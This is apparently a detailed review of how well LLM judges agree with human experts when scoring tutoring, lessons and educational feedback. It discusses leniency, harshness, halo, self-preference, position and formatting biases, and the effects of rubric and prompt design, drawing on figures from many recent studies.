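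The most careful measurement of halo in LLM judges used student essays, not teaching. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated how much a judge's scores for different aspects of an essay moved together beyond what the essay's real quality would explain. Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored two sets of English essays that two trained people had also scored. On each set, one of the two people had a halo at least as strong as any model's. In a separate test on Portuguese essays, requesting each score in a separate call roughly halved the halo of the cheaper models.

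Halo therefore occurs in human raters as well as models, and it affects how to read a table of scores. If a model produces nine scores in one response, they may contain much less information than nine independent scores would.

### Leniency and its opposite

Several studies have found that LLM judges rate educational material leniently. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, 20 maths and science teachers rated lesson activities that three AI systems had written using Gemini 2.5 Flash. An LLM judge, which the paper doesn't name, rated the same activities on the same rubric. The judge's average scores for the three systems ranged from 10.1 to 10.6 out of 11, and the teachers' ranged from 9.05 to 10.05. The judge and the teachers ranked the systems in the same order.

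A gap of half a point to a point is small. The bigger problem is that the judge gave full marks for active learning to all 120 activities it scored, including 90 that the teachers didn't see. Active learning was the only criterion on which the teachers' scores differed significantly between the systems. The teachers also wrote that some handouts needed a lot of editing and some lessons had unrealistic timings.

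Perfect scores can also affect which criteria developers keep. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. The team's technical lead said that if most outputs had perfect scores on a criterion, that criterion might not be important, and the team would try another. This makes sense if the outputs really are perfect, but if the judge can't detect their faults, the team may be dropping the criterion it most needs.

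*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Koutcheme and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged AI feedback on 150 programming students' requests for help. GPT-4 rated the feedback more favourably than human experts did. Its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.48 on whether the feedback found every problem in the student's code, but only 0.22 on whether it found at least one problem.

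Other LLM judges are too harsh. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of 12 models scored Brazilian exam-practice essays lower than the human markers did. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below the human markers, and the one exception, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that the main problem with an LLM judge in a working educational product was too many false alarms. It would therefore be a mistake to correct a judge's scores for leniency without first checking that the judge is lenient.

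### Two experts and twelve science units

He and colleagues' study of science materials, published in February 2026, looked at the reasons for scores as well as the scores themselves. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each applied the nine EQuIP items to 12 units in life, physical and earth science. That makes 324 outputs, each with a score, a rationale and a suggestion. Two experts in science education then accepted or rejected each part, giving 648 judgements of the scores. (The paper also describes these as 648 outputs.)

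| Model | Average score, 0–3 | Scores accepted | Rationales accepted | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84% | 85% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87% | 92% | 89% |

In the study by He and colleagues, the experts accepted about 65% of the scores in earth science, 71% in life science and 72% in physical science. The study doesn't break down agreement by rubric item.

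Gemini's average score of 2.96 means that at least 95% of its scores were 3s. It looks like the best judge, but the researchers had deliberately chosen units from well-regarded programmes, so a judge that gave every unit a 3 without reading it would have done about as well. GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same score in 88 of 108 cases, compared with about 84 expected by chance for two models that used 3 as often as they did. The experts also saw each score before deciding whether to accept it, which may have made it easier to agree. These results don't show whether Gemini or GPT-4o would have noticed a poor unit.

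The experts accepted most of Claude's rationales but rejected most of its scores. Claude apparently identified real features of the units but judged them more severely than the experts would have.

For example, one lesson has fifth-graders design insulation to keep a cup of water warm. Claude gave it a 1, partly because the students didn't have to explain why their design worked. Gemini gave it a 3, quoting the lesson and noting that students analysed real temperature data and revised their designs. GPT-4o gave it a 2 and praised its real-world application but cited little evidence.

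The two experts disagreed in a similar way about the lesson on balancing sculptures. One gave it a 3 because students predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts students to use scientific ideas such as force, so the lesson could turn into arts and crafts. Claude marked down the insulation lesson for much the same reason. The disagreement over both lessons is about whether a good science lesson has to make the science explicit, and experts hold both views.

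He and colleagues suggest that Claude is strict because of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow written principles. They didn't test this. Sunkavalli's results make this explanation less likely, at least for essays, because Claude models varied so much. Sonnet 4.5 was 56 points harsher than the human markers and Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points harsher. Amazon's Nova Lite fell between them, at 148 points.

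### Credit for asking a question

Good tutors ask questions, so a judge may give credit for a question that does no teaching. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chemistry conversation scored by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025. The student has almost found the term "supercritical fluid". The tutor gives the full term, explains it, and then asks, "Can you recall why we call it 'supercritical'?", and adds that the name has to do with passing a critical point.

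The human annotators decided that this reply didn't guide the student or give them a useful next step, because the tutor had already explained the answer. The LLM judge gave the reply credit for both because it contained a question and left the student something to recall.

This judge otherwise agreed well with human raters. On tutor messages that three people had also labelled, its agreement with them (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.94 and 1.00 for recognising mistakes, leaking the answer and tone. Agreement was lower, at 0.79, for guidance and for next steps, where a rater has to decide whether a question helps the student.

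*Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) found a similar difference. Models judged the quality of tutors' praise correctly 83% to 89% of the time, but the quality of tutors' responses to students' maths errors only 73% to 77% of the time. A good response to an error is often indirect, so there may be no particular phrase for a model to look for.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

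One common explanation is that models have seen too little real teaching. Much of it happens in private conversations, which a team followed by Szymanski and colleagues struggled to collect. The team wanted to record experts advising instructors but gave up because recording would have threatened confidentiality. It then staged a few conversations, whose transcripts needed extensive cleaning, and finally had 18 experts type replies to a simulated instructor.

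This shows why good examples are scarce, but not that scarcity makes models bad judges. Bueno and colleagues' fine-tuned models did no better than guessing the same score every time, which suggests that more examples may not be enough, though the noisy scores in that dataset may also be to blame.

Another possible cause is preference training. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and most people who ask a question want a complete answer. A model trained this way might also prefer tutors who give complete answers. In Petukhova and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 gave high marks to its own fully worked solutions, which fits this explanation.

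The blind comparison fits this explanation less well. On a subset of 45 problems, annotators found 40 messages in which human tutors told students the answer or a step, and none from the AI tutor. The models preferred the AI tutor, by the largest margin on scaffolding. So with a definition of scaffolding in the prompt, they evidently didn't reward tutors for giving answers away. No study seems to have tested the explanation directly by comparing the same model's judgements of teaching before and after preference training.

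There is better evidence that vague rubrics cause disagreement. Zhao and colleagues traced the extra credit for questions to their rubric, which had a rule for doubtful cases of answer leaking but none for guidance or next steps. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judges gave exam answers higher scores and agreed less with one another when they had no rubric. But most of that rubric's benefit came from the official answer, and questions such as how a teacher should respond to a confused child rarely have one.

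The way researchers define success can matter even more. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) used three methods to decide whether a maths tutor had corrected a misconception in the same 2,250 conversations, and the success rate ranged from 42.1% to 81.3% depending on the method. Two careful raters could differ by that much simply because nobody told them which method to use. Clear definitions help only if the judge follows them, and GPT-4o didn't always do so when it judged creativity.

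Missing context can mislead people as well as models. In the blind comparison, neither the educators nor the models saw the student's original solution. The AI tutor built on that solution if part of it matched a stored one, and otherwise started again. On engagement, the educators preferred the AI tutor when it built on the student's work (an average score of +1.42) and the human tutor when it started again (−0.84). Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the educators thought the AI tutor was ignoring the student for no reason. The models lacked the same information, so its absence can't easily explain why they disagreed with the educators. Missing context is a much better explanation when observers watch a video and the model reads only a transcript.

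Researchers have also found general biases in LLM judges, which may favour the first option, longer text or their own writing. Evidence on teaching is uneven:

- **Position:** Pal Chowdhury and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. Reversing the order changed the model's choice in about 17% of cases, though a few of these might have changed on a simple repeat. Scoring each reply separately, as in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), avoids the problem.
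- **Own-model preference:** Chen and colleagues compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 with feedback from nine teaching assistants on students' explanations of computer code. When o1 was the judge, it scored its own feedback higher, and the assistants' feedback lower, than three researchers did.
- **Length:** None of these studies varied the length of a tutor's reply while keeping the teaching the same. Chen and colleagues mention a small physics study in which people found AI feedback more helpful than human feedback, perhaps because it was longer, so the preference may not be specific to models.

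Judges may favour text from their own company's models because the style is familiar. In the blind comparison, Qwen2.5-72B favoured the GPT-4 tutor even more than GPT-4o did. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also cites research that links the bias to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which company's model wrote it. If so, using a judge from a different company wouldn't fully remove the bias.

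### When is a disagreement an error?

Some disagreement between LLM judges and experts is to be expected, because experts also disagree with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that on subjective rubrics a judge can't be expected to agree with human raters more than the raters agree among themselves. This is a fair standard for comparing a judge with one person, but not with the average of several, which is less noisy.

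Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that the judge is right. In the study of AI-written lesson activities, agreement among the 20 teachers was slightly worse than chance (overall kappa = −0.016). With scores that inconsistent, whether the judge matched them would prove little about the judge.

Some disagreements are errors whatever view of teaching one holds. A judge is wrong if it misreads what the tutor wrote or uses a different definition from the one it was given. If its choice depends on which conversation comes first, the choice is unjustified, even if it happens to pick the better tutor.

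A disagreement is more defensible if a qualified person with the same evidence could give the same score for the same reason. Claude's score of 1 for the insulation lesson passes this test, because one of the experts made a very similar criticism of the sculpture lesson. But this can't justify all of Claude's low scores. The two experts rejected 63% of them on average, so they must have agreed in rejecting at least 26%.

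The chemistry conversation contains both sorts of disagreement. Before revealing the term, the tutor asked the student to guess what the special state is called. The annotators thought this was vocabulary recall of little value. The judge counted it as a next step because the rubric accepted tasks that ask a student to identify something, which is a reasonable reading. The judge's decision to give credit for the later question is much harder to defend, because the tutor had just explained the answer.

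A rubric can turn a reasonable difference of opinion into an error. If a school district's rubric requires every science lesson to have students explain why their design works, then a 3 for a lesson without such an explanation is wrong. If the rubric doesn't specify whether this is required, as seems to have been the case for the two experts, a single score doesn't show that the scorer made a choice the district might want to make for itself.

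## Why do some studies find near-perfect agreement and others very little?

Published figures for agreement between LLM judges and people range from about zero, for some qualities of classroom lessons, to a perfect 1.00, for whether a tutor softens a correction. Some judges are better than others, but much of the variation comes from what researchers asked the judge to do, whom they compared it with and how they counted matches. In a study of forum answers, Li and colleagues at Columbia University gave the same judges five tasks and then tested them on unfamiliar answers.

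### Five kinds of help on a course forum

For this study, published in September 2025, Li and colleagues took 300 questions that 116 students had posted on course forums at a large US university, in subjects from criminal law to transportation systems. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, answered each question twice, once with no other students' posts in its prompt and once with the ten most similar ones. The researchers chose this model because they wanted answers that varied in how well they taught.

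Two master's students in education scored the 600 answers. For each kind of help, they gave a 0 for no attempt, a 1 for a weak attempt and a 2 for a strong one. They scored the fifth kind, getting students to build on one another's ideas, only for answers written with the other posts. The intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.78, and they gave the same score about 87% of the time.

The difference between a 1 and a 2 often depends on how specific the answer is. In one of the rubric's examples, a student doesn't understand how taxpayers "bunch" deductions into a single year. An answer that only explains the method scores 0 for metacognition, which means students' awareness of their own understanding. Adding a vague suggestion to consider why the timing matters raises the score to 1. A 2 requires something like asking the student to work through an example in their own words and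 check whether it makes sense.

The researchers tested two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on half of the answers. The table gives accuracy first and weighted F1 second, as percentages. The "constant guess" column shows the estimated results for a judge that always gives the most common score, based on the human scores for all 600 answers.

| Kind of help | Constant guess | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
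|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarifying confusion | 85 / 79 | 85 / 84 | 88 / 86 |
| 2. Deepening subject understanding | 57 / 41 | 58 / 56 | 62 / 53 |
| 3. Higher-order thinking | 45 / 28 | 47 / 47 | 49 / 41 |
| 4. Metacognition | 61 / 46 | 31 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| 5. Building knowledge together | 56 / 40 | 41 / 42 | 39 / 33 |

GPT-4o's weighted F1 falls from 84 at Level 1 to 47 at Level 3 and 30 at Level 4. Li and colleagues conclude that the judges do decently at the lower levels and worse at the higher ones, but comparing the judges with a constant guess suggests a different conclusion.

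At Level 1, the annotators gave 85% of the answers a 2 and none of them a 0. GPT-4o was no more accurate than a judge that gave every answer a 2. Its F1 was higher than that judge's because it found some of the weak answers. But even in this result, its best, its accuracy and F1 together imply only modest agreement, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.35.

At Level 3, GPT-4o's F1 was 19 points above the constant guess, its largest advantage on any level, though its accuracy was only about two points higher. It clearly failed at Level 4, where it matched the annotators on 31% of the answers, while always giving a 1 would have matched them on about 61%. Disagreement between the annotators can't explain this, because even if every disagreement in the study had been about metacognition, they would still have given the same score to about 41% of those answers.

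The results for subject understanding are also weaker than they look. Llama's answers usually scored lower when it was given other students' posts, apparently because the answers focused on linking the posts together. Guessing a score of 1 for every answer written with those posts and 2 for every answer written without them would have been right about 71% of the time. No judge in the study was right more than 65% of the time.

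### What examples and extra training added

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the judges with SIMBA, a program that tests a prompt on small batches of scored answers and adds rules or worked examples that raise accuracy. When they optimised the prompt separately for each level, GPT-4o's F1 for metacognition rose from 30 to 59. Its average over the five levels rose only from 52 to 56, and its F1 for subject understanding fell from 56 to 53. GPT-4o-mini's average rose more, from 52 to 60.

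The 28-point gain from a better prompt suggests that GPT-4o could already recognise attempts to make students reflect, but used a different threshold from the annotators to separate weak attempts from strong ones. It may also have learned from the examples that most answers score 1. Even with the better prompt, its accuracy was 58%, slightly lower than always guessing the same score would achieve.

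The researchers also fine-tuned three small open models on about 1,200 examples for each level. GPT-4.1-nano wrote most of these examples, producing a question and an answer meant to deserve a particular score. Training raised the F1 of Qwen3-8B (2025) for higher-order thinking from 49 to 65, the best result at that level. ModernBERT, a small 2024 model that classifies text instead of writing it, had the best result for metacognition, with an F1 of 60 and an accuracy of 68%. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, from 13 to 55 on higher-order thinking, mostly because it did so badly before training.

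At Level 5, even the best judge was right only 49% of the time, while always giving a 1 would have been right about 56% of the time. The judges didn't receive the other students' posts, so they couldn't check whether an answer represented those students' ideas correctly.

### The same judges on unfamiliar answers

Li and colleagues tested the judges on two new sets of answers, but only for clarifying confusion, where the judges had seemed most reliable. One set had 180 answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, and the other had Llama-3's answers to 104 questions from the forums of Stanford's online courses. The researchers also ran the judges again after removing the Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

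| Judge | Original test | Other models' answers | Without Markdown | Other forum | Without Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 72 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, prompt optimised on all levels | 85 | 73 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 87 | 61 | 73 | 80 | 77 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 85 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 65 |

Every judge became less accurate, and a common error was to give too high a score. The judges may have kept giving 2s, as they had on the original test, while fewer of the answers deserved them, rather than becoming more lenient. On the other models' answers, the GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judges had accuracies of 72% or 73% and F1 scores of 62 to 67. A judge that gave every answer a 2 would get about the same figures if 73% of the answers deserved it.

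The fine-tuned judges had a different problem. They had learned from answers in Llama-3's style, which uses less Markdown than the newer models do, and removing the formatting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12 points. The teaching in those answers hadn't changed. On the other forum, where Llama-3 had written the answers, removing the formatting made the judges less accurate, which fits the same explanation. (That set is small, so a change of a few points is only a few answers, but ModernBERT's fall of nine points is harder to dismiss.)

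GPT-4o's accuracy on the other models' answers was the same with and without Markdown. This gives little support to Li and colleagues' suggestion that removing Markdown also stops prompted judges from favouring their own style of writing.

### Where agreement was much higher

A year later, in *EduFair-Bench* (September 2026), Zhao and colleagues reported far better figures for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. They were testing whether AI tutors treat students from different backgrounds equally, and needed a judge to label every message. Three researchers in AI for education labelled 180 tutor messages on the same five questions as the judge. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

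| Question about the tutor's message | Among the three people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address the student's mistake? | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Does it leak the answer? | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Does it guide the student through a step? | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Does it leave the student something to do? | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Does it soften the correction? | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(An appendix to the paper puts the judge's figure for leaked answers at 0.94 or above, but the results table gives 0.87.)

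The judge agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another. These agreement figures are corrected for chance, so always choosing the most common label could not produce them, though it could produce GPT-4o's 85% for clarifying confusion.

However, the annotators had refined the rubric over four workshops, where they labelled conversations, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They seem to have used the same 180 messages in the workshops as in the final test. They assigned the final labels after the researchers had finalised the rubric and before any further discussion, so they weren't negotiating individual labels. But they had probably already seen the difficult messages and rewritten the definitions with those messages in mind.

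The rubric in the judge's prompt said that a question earns no credit for guidance if the tutor answers it in the same message. The judge failed to apply this rule when it gave credit to the chemistry tutor that answered its own question about the word "supercritical", so a gap in the rubric doesn't fully explain that mistake.

In *SocraticRepair*, Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) built a tutor that helps students debug Python programs. An unnamed LLM judge scored each of the tutor's messages from 0 to 2 on six qualities and marked whether it revealed the solution too early. To check the judge, a third-year computer science undergraduate scored 40 messages. Agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for revealing the solution too early, 0.81 for technical correctness and 0.66 for adapting to what the student had just said, with the other four qualities in between.

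That order is plausible, but with 40 messages the differences could be luck. There was only one human scorer, so we can't compare the judge's agreement with a person to the agreement between two people. The 40 messages may not have been typical. In the main comparison, the judge found that tutors revealed the solution in 4% of messages, which would be one or two in a sample of 40. For kappa to be 0.83, the judge and the student must each have found at least six.

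### Two correlations of 0.82

*DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and human raters. The raters were ten students, from undergraduates to PhD students, who compared the paper's tutoring system with a simple AI tutor in 45 pairs of sessions. Two students saw each pair and chose the better session on ten qualities, such as personalisation, vividness and the factual grounding of the practice questions. If they disagreed, the researchers counted a tie.

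The researchers then calculated how often people and the judge each preferred DeepTutor on each of the ten qualities. The correlation between those ten pairs of percentages shows that DeepTutor's lead was largest on much the same qualities for people and the judge. But the judge could have matched all ten percentages while preferring DeepTutor in different sessions than people did. Correlations between systems' average scores have the same weakness. Because there are only ten points here, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.96.

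*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.82, but over 100 individual answers. A subject expert and an LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it covered the teaching points in an expert's model answer. This is much better evidence that a judge can score single answers, but the task is easier than judging teaching in general because the model answer already contains the points that matter.

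On the same 100 answers, linear-weighted kappa was 0.66, which looks less impressive than 0.82. The researchers also used these answers to calibrate the judge, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

### Which differences explain the gap?

LLM judges usually agree with people more about visible behaviour than about things that need interpretation. This pattern appears within single studies, where the judge and the raters stay the same. In *EduFair-Bench*, the judge agreed with human annotators less about guidance than about recognising mistakes. The annotators' agreement with each other fell by about the same amount, so the judge wasn't uniquely bad at interpretation.

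LLM judges may do best on qualities that reliably show in the wording. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings of tutors' replies matched those of experienced tutors much more closely for caring than for usefulness. Caring certainly needs interpretation, but caring replies often contain recognisable phrases, while a useful hint can take almost any form.

LLM judges also need access to the evidence. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 67 recorded dialogues in which medical students practised consultations. The intraclass correlation between the model's scores on an exam checklist and human scores was only 0.41, but it was 0.85 for exercises that involved just a patient, with no documents to analyse. The human raters' agreement with each other on naturalness, fluency and coherence was between −0.13 and 0.13, so there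 was hardly any shared opinion for a judge to match.

Yes-or-no labels also seem to help. In *MisconceptDialogue*, four LLMs judged whether a maths tutor had corrected a student's misconception. Their kappas with the majority vote of three people were 0.79 to 0.91 on 100 clear conversations and 0.74 to 0.87 on 100 borderline ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best on both sets. The people's average kappa with one another was only 0.51 to 0.55, but a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion. If the three people's errors were independent, even a perfect judge would reach a kappa of only about 0.9 with their majority vote.

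Yet the same study found almost no agreement between judges from different model families (an intraclass correlation near zero). Judges that all match the same human labels this closely must also largely match one another on those labels, so the low figure must come from other scores or other conversations. The researchers attribute the low agreement to judges having different standards. Different standards would be a problem for any rubric with grades, because two judges can agree on which of two replies is better and still disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

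The forum study fits this explanation. At Level 4, the annotators gave 61% of the answers a 1, the score for a weak attempt, so agreement depended almost entirely on where the judge set the upper and lower limits of a weak attempt. But grades aren't always a serious obstacle to agreement. The programming judge had a correlation of 0.82 on a six-point scale.

The length of the text matters less than one might expect. *MisconceptDialogue* reports high agreement on whole conversations, while GPT-4o did badly on single forum answers. Lessons are also difficult because the model has to weigh many good and bad moments against one another to produce a single score, usually without the video that the observers watched. Judging whether one misconception was corrected is simpler, however long the conversation.

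It's hard to say how much the choice of human raters matters. Agreement tends to be highest when the raters come from computing or AI research, and models have agreed less with education students and certified classroom observers. Models may have learned a computer scientist's idea of good teaching, but the education specialists also had harder tasks, and none of these studies had both groups score the same items. GPT-4o's results on caring show that a model can agree well with raters who have teaching experience.

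We also can't tell how much *EduFair-Bench* gained from refining its rubric on what seem to be its test messages. A study that reuses its test items can't detect a drop in accuracy on new ones. Li and colleagues kept their test answers separate when they optimised their prompts, and their accuracy still fell by more than ten points when they moved to other models' answers.

The age of the models is another possible explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were more than a year old when the forum study came out, while most of the high figures come from newer models. A strong model from late 2026 might do much better on metacognition. But newer models don't always agree closely with human raters. GPT-5's ratings of the organisation of Hong Kong kindergarten classes had a correlation of only 0.12 with those of trained raters.

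### From benchmark conversations to real students

A judge can also pass its test and then be used to score very different conversations. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score more than 9,000 chats from nine collections. Four collections were benchmarks built to show good tutoring, and five came from chatbots that real students had used. The judge scored each exchange on how much the chatbot guided the student instead of giving the answer, and on how much the student followed that guidance.

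The researchers adjusted the rubric on 100 chats until the judge's scores matched their own. They then tested the guidance score on 550 maths benchmark examples that people had labelled as high or low in scaffolding. The judge matched these labels 93.8% of the time, but telling high from low is easier than scoring on the full five-point scale.

Two people reviewed the judge's scores for the students' side of 282 chats and agreed with 79% of them. Seeing the scores first probably made it easier to agree. The two reviewers agreed moderately with each other about which scores were right, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.58. This measure corrects for chance and works better than kappa when some labels are much more common than others. They had most trouble deciding whether a student had only answered the tutor's question or had also added an idea.

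Real students were much less cooperative than the ones in the benchmarks. On a scale from −1 (the student takes over) to +1 (the student follows the tutor), the benchmarks averaged 0.59 to 0.80, while four of the five collections from real students averaged between −0.07 and 0.36. The fifth, a set of Khan Academy chats that its creators had filtered for effective use, averaged 0.68.

The judge's 93.8% therefore comes from a kind of conversation that is uncommon in practice. Some of the 100 chats the researchers used to adjust the rubric came from real students, but their separate test of the guidance score used only benchmark examples. Good teaching may also be different when students ignore the tutor's questions or demand the answer. Neagu and colleagues point out that a guiding question can help a student who is making progress but frustrate one who has been stuck for hours and needs a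 direct answer. Their rubric gives the direct answer the lowest score in both cases, and the chat may not show how long the student has been stuck.

The final table compares the studies and includes the Hong Kong kindergarten study as an example of whole lessons. "Separate test" means that the researchers tested the judge on items they had not used to adjust the rubric or prompt.

| Study and judge | What the judge scored | Labels | Human raters | Separate test? | Unit of comparison | Agreement |
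|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: GPT-4o | Five kinds of help in a forum answer | 0 to 2 | Two education master's students | Yes | Single answers | Weighted F1 from 84 (clarifying) to 30 (metacognition) |
| *EduFair-Bench*: gpt-oss-120b | Teaching moves in one tutor message | Yes or no | Three AI-for-education researchers | Apparently not | Single messages | Alpha 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Kopytskyi and colleagues: unnamed model | Seven qualities of one tutor message | 0 to 2, and one yes or no | One computer science undergraduate | Unclear | Single messages | Kappa 0.66 to 0.83 |
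| *DeepTutor*: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ten qualities of a whole session | Better, worse or tie | Ten university students | Unclear | Averages for ten qualities | Correlation 0.82 |
| *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*: LLM with a model answer | Coverage of teaching points in one answer | 0 to 5 | One subject expert | No | Single answers | Kappa 0.66, correlation 0.82 |
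| *MisconceptDialogue*: four models, including GPT-5-mini | Whether a conversation corrected a misconception | Yes or no | Majority of three people | Unclear | Single conversations | Kappa 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Neagu and colleagues: GPT-5-mini | How much the tutor guides the student | High or low | Existing benchmark labels | Probably | Single examples | Accuracy 93.8% |
| Fong and colleagues: GPT-5 | Ten dimensions of a 15- to 20-minute class | 1 to 7 | Trained CLASS raters | Yes | Single sessions, by dimension | Correlation 0.03 to 0.44 |

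## How much does the prompt change the result?

Changing a judge's prompt can affect its agreement with people more than switching to another model does. The most useful change seems to be telling the judge what a good reply to the specific problem would contain. Other common advice, such as having the judge reason before it scores, helps some judges and may harm others. Researchers have tested several of these choices only on student essays or general chatbot answers, so their effect on judging teaching is less certain.

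### A rubric written for one problem

*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tutors on 770 maths problems. Each comes with images of handwritten work that stops at a difficult step. The tutor has to explain what the student should notice, which operation to use and how to carry it out, without going further.

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), gave each reply a 0 or 1 on six criteria, four of them specific to the problem. In one problem, the student has reached ln(x) · e^(−ln(x)) = ln(5). The reference answer is to notice that ln(x) doesn't match the exponent, −ln(x), and to multiply both sides by −1. A general rubric would only say that the tutor should identify the key step. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the problem-specific rubrics from the reference answers, and annotators checked all of them and corrected about 13%.

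The researchers compared this judge with one that had no rubric. The table shows the correlations with expert scores.

| Judge | Spearman | Pearson | Pearson on 100 further items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rubric | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.449 |
| With the rubric | 0.652 | 0.725 | 0.893 |

About two thirds of the further items were hard problems, and on the 49 hardest the judge without a rubric had a correlation of only 0.16. One likely reason is that the rubric includes the correct next step. Without it, the judge has to work out the maths itself and may accept a plausible wrong step. The rubric therefore provides both clearer criteria and the answer, and the experiment can't separate how much each contributes to the gain.

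Yang and colleagues also report that o4-mini's scores had a correlation above 0.98 with those of a second judge, Qwen3-30B. That correlation is between average scores for 12 tutors, so it is weak evidence of how well the judges agree on single replies. Their breakdown for four of the tutors is more informative. The two judges' averages never differed by more than 0.06 on the problem-specific criteria, but they differed by as much as 0.25 on brevity and coherence, which had the same wording for every problem.

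General rubrics can help too. In *iRULER* (2026), two university writing tutors scored student essays. Their scores agreed more closely with those of a rubric-based judge (weighted kappa of 0.88) than with those of another judge that the paper calls Text-LLM (0.76). But a rubric can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task, as Wang and Demszky found when they added score descriptions to ChatGPT's prompt.

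A longer rubric isn't necessarily better. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a study of AI-written research reports, found that short examples inside each criterion improved agreement with people, but agreement fell by 15–20% when a language model expanded the criteria automatically. Yang and colleagues instead kept examples out of their scoring conditions, banning phrases like "such as" in case they misled the judge. Both choices are reasonable, because examples help when many answers would be acceptable but can lead the judge to accept wrong answers when only one next step is right.

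### A model answer, and reasoning before the verdict

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the more systematic comparisons of judge prompts. The benchmark covers teaching English as a second language, with tasks such as planning a 45-minute lesson for teenagers. The judge checks each response against one criterion at a time, such as whether the lesson's timings are realistic.

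The researchers tested three judges on Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to 48 tasks. They compared the verdicts with the majority view of language-education practitioners, most of them with more than ten years' experience. One prompt included a reference answer and allowed only a verdict. Another was the same without the reference answer. The third included the reference answer, definitions of pass and fail, and three worked examples, and had the judge write a critique before its verdict. The table shows kappa, with accuracy in brackets.

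| Judge | Reference answer, verdict only | No reference answer, verdict only | Reference answer, critique and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | 0.746 (91.1%) | 0.698 (89.4%) | 0.594 (85.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.719 (90.2%) | 0.664 (88.1%) | 0.561 (84.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.681 (88.7%) | 0.631 (86.9%) | 0.518 (82.8%) |

The reference answer raised kappa by about 0.05 for every judge. The critique and examples lowered it by about 0.16, which is more than twice the gap between the best and worst judges on any one prompt. (The paper's main text credits the judge it finally chose, Sonnet 4.6, with a kappa of 0.746, but according to the appendix that figure is DeepSeek's.)

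The reference answers were useful even though they weren't clearly better than the responses under review. In a blind comparison, practitioners preferred them to Sonnet 4.6's responses only 51.3% of the time. A reference answer may help more by showing what a criterion means in the case being judged than by setting a standard of excellence.

The judges also scored the reference answers, which they were supposed to find satisfactory. This time, neither prompt included a reference answer for comparison.

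| Judge | Verdict only | Critique and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.672 (89.9%) | 0.561 (85.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.629 (88.2%) | 0.519 (84.3%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.598 (87.1%) | 0.472 (82.7%) |

The critique and examples reduced agreement again, by 0.11 to 0.13. DeepSeek went from best to worst, so the ranking of judges depends on the test. This second test is less convincing, because the practitioners marked only 80.9% of the criteria as met in the reference answers. A judge that disagreed with the "expected" verdict may sometimes have been right.

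Verdicts were also less repeatable when the prompt included a critique and examples. The researchers ran each prompt three times on five tasks, adding Kimi K2.5 as a fourth judge. On average, 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the prompt included the reference answer but no critique, compared with 83% when it included the reference answer, a critique and examples.

Edgell and colleagues always added the critique and the worked examples together, so either could have made the results worse. They also list an allowance of 1,024 tokens for the judges' built-in reasoning, so even the "verdict only" judges may have reasoned before scoring. The results therefore don't show that judges shouldn't reason before they score.

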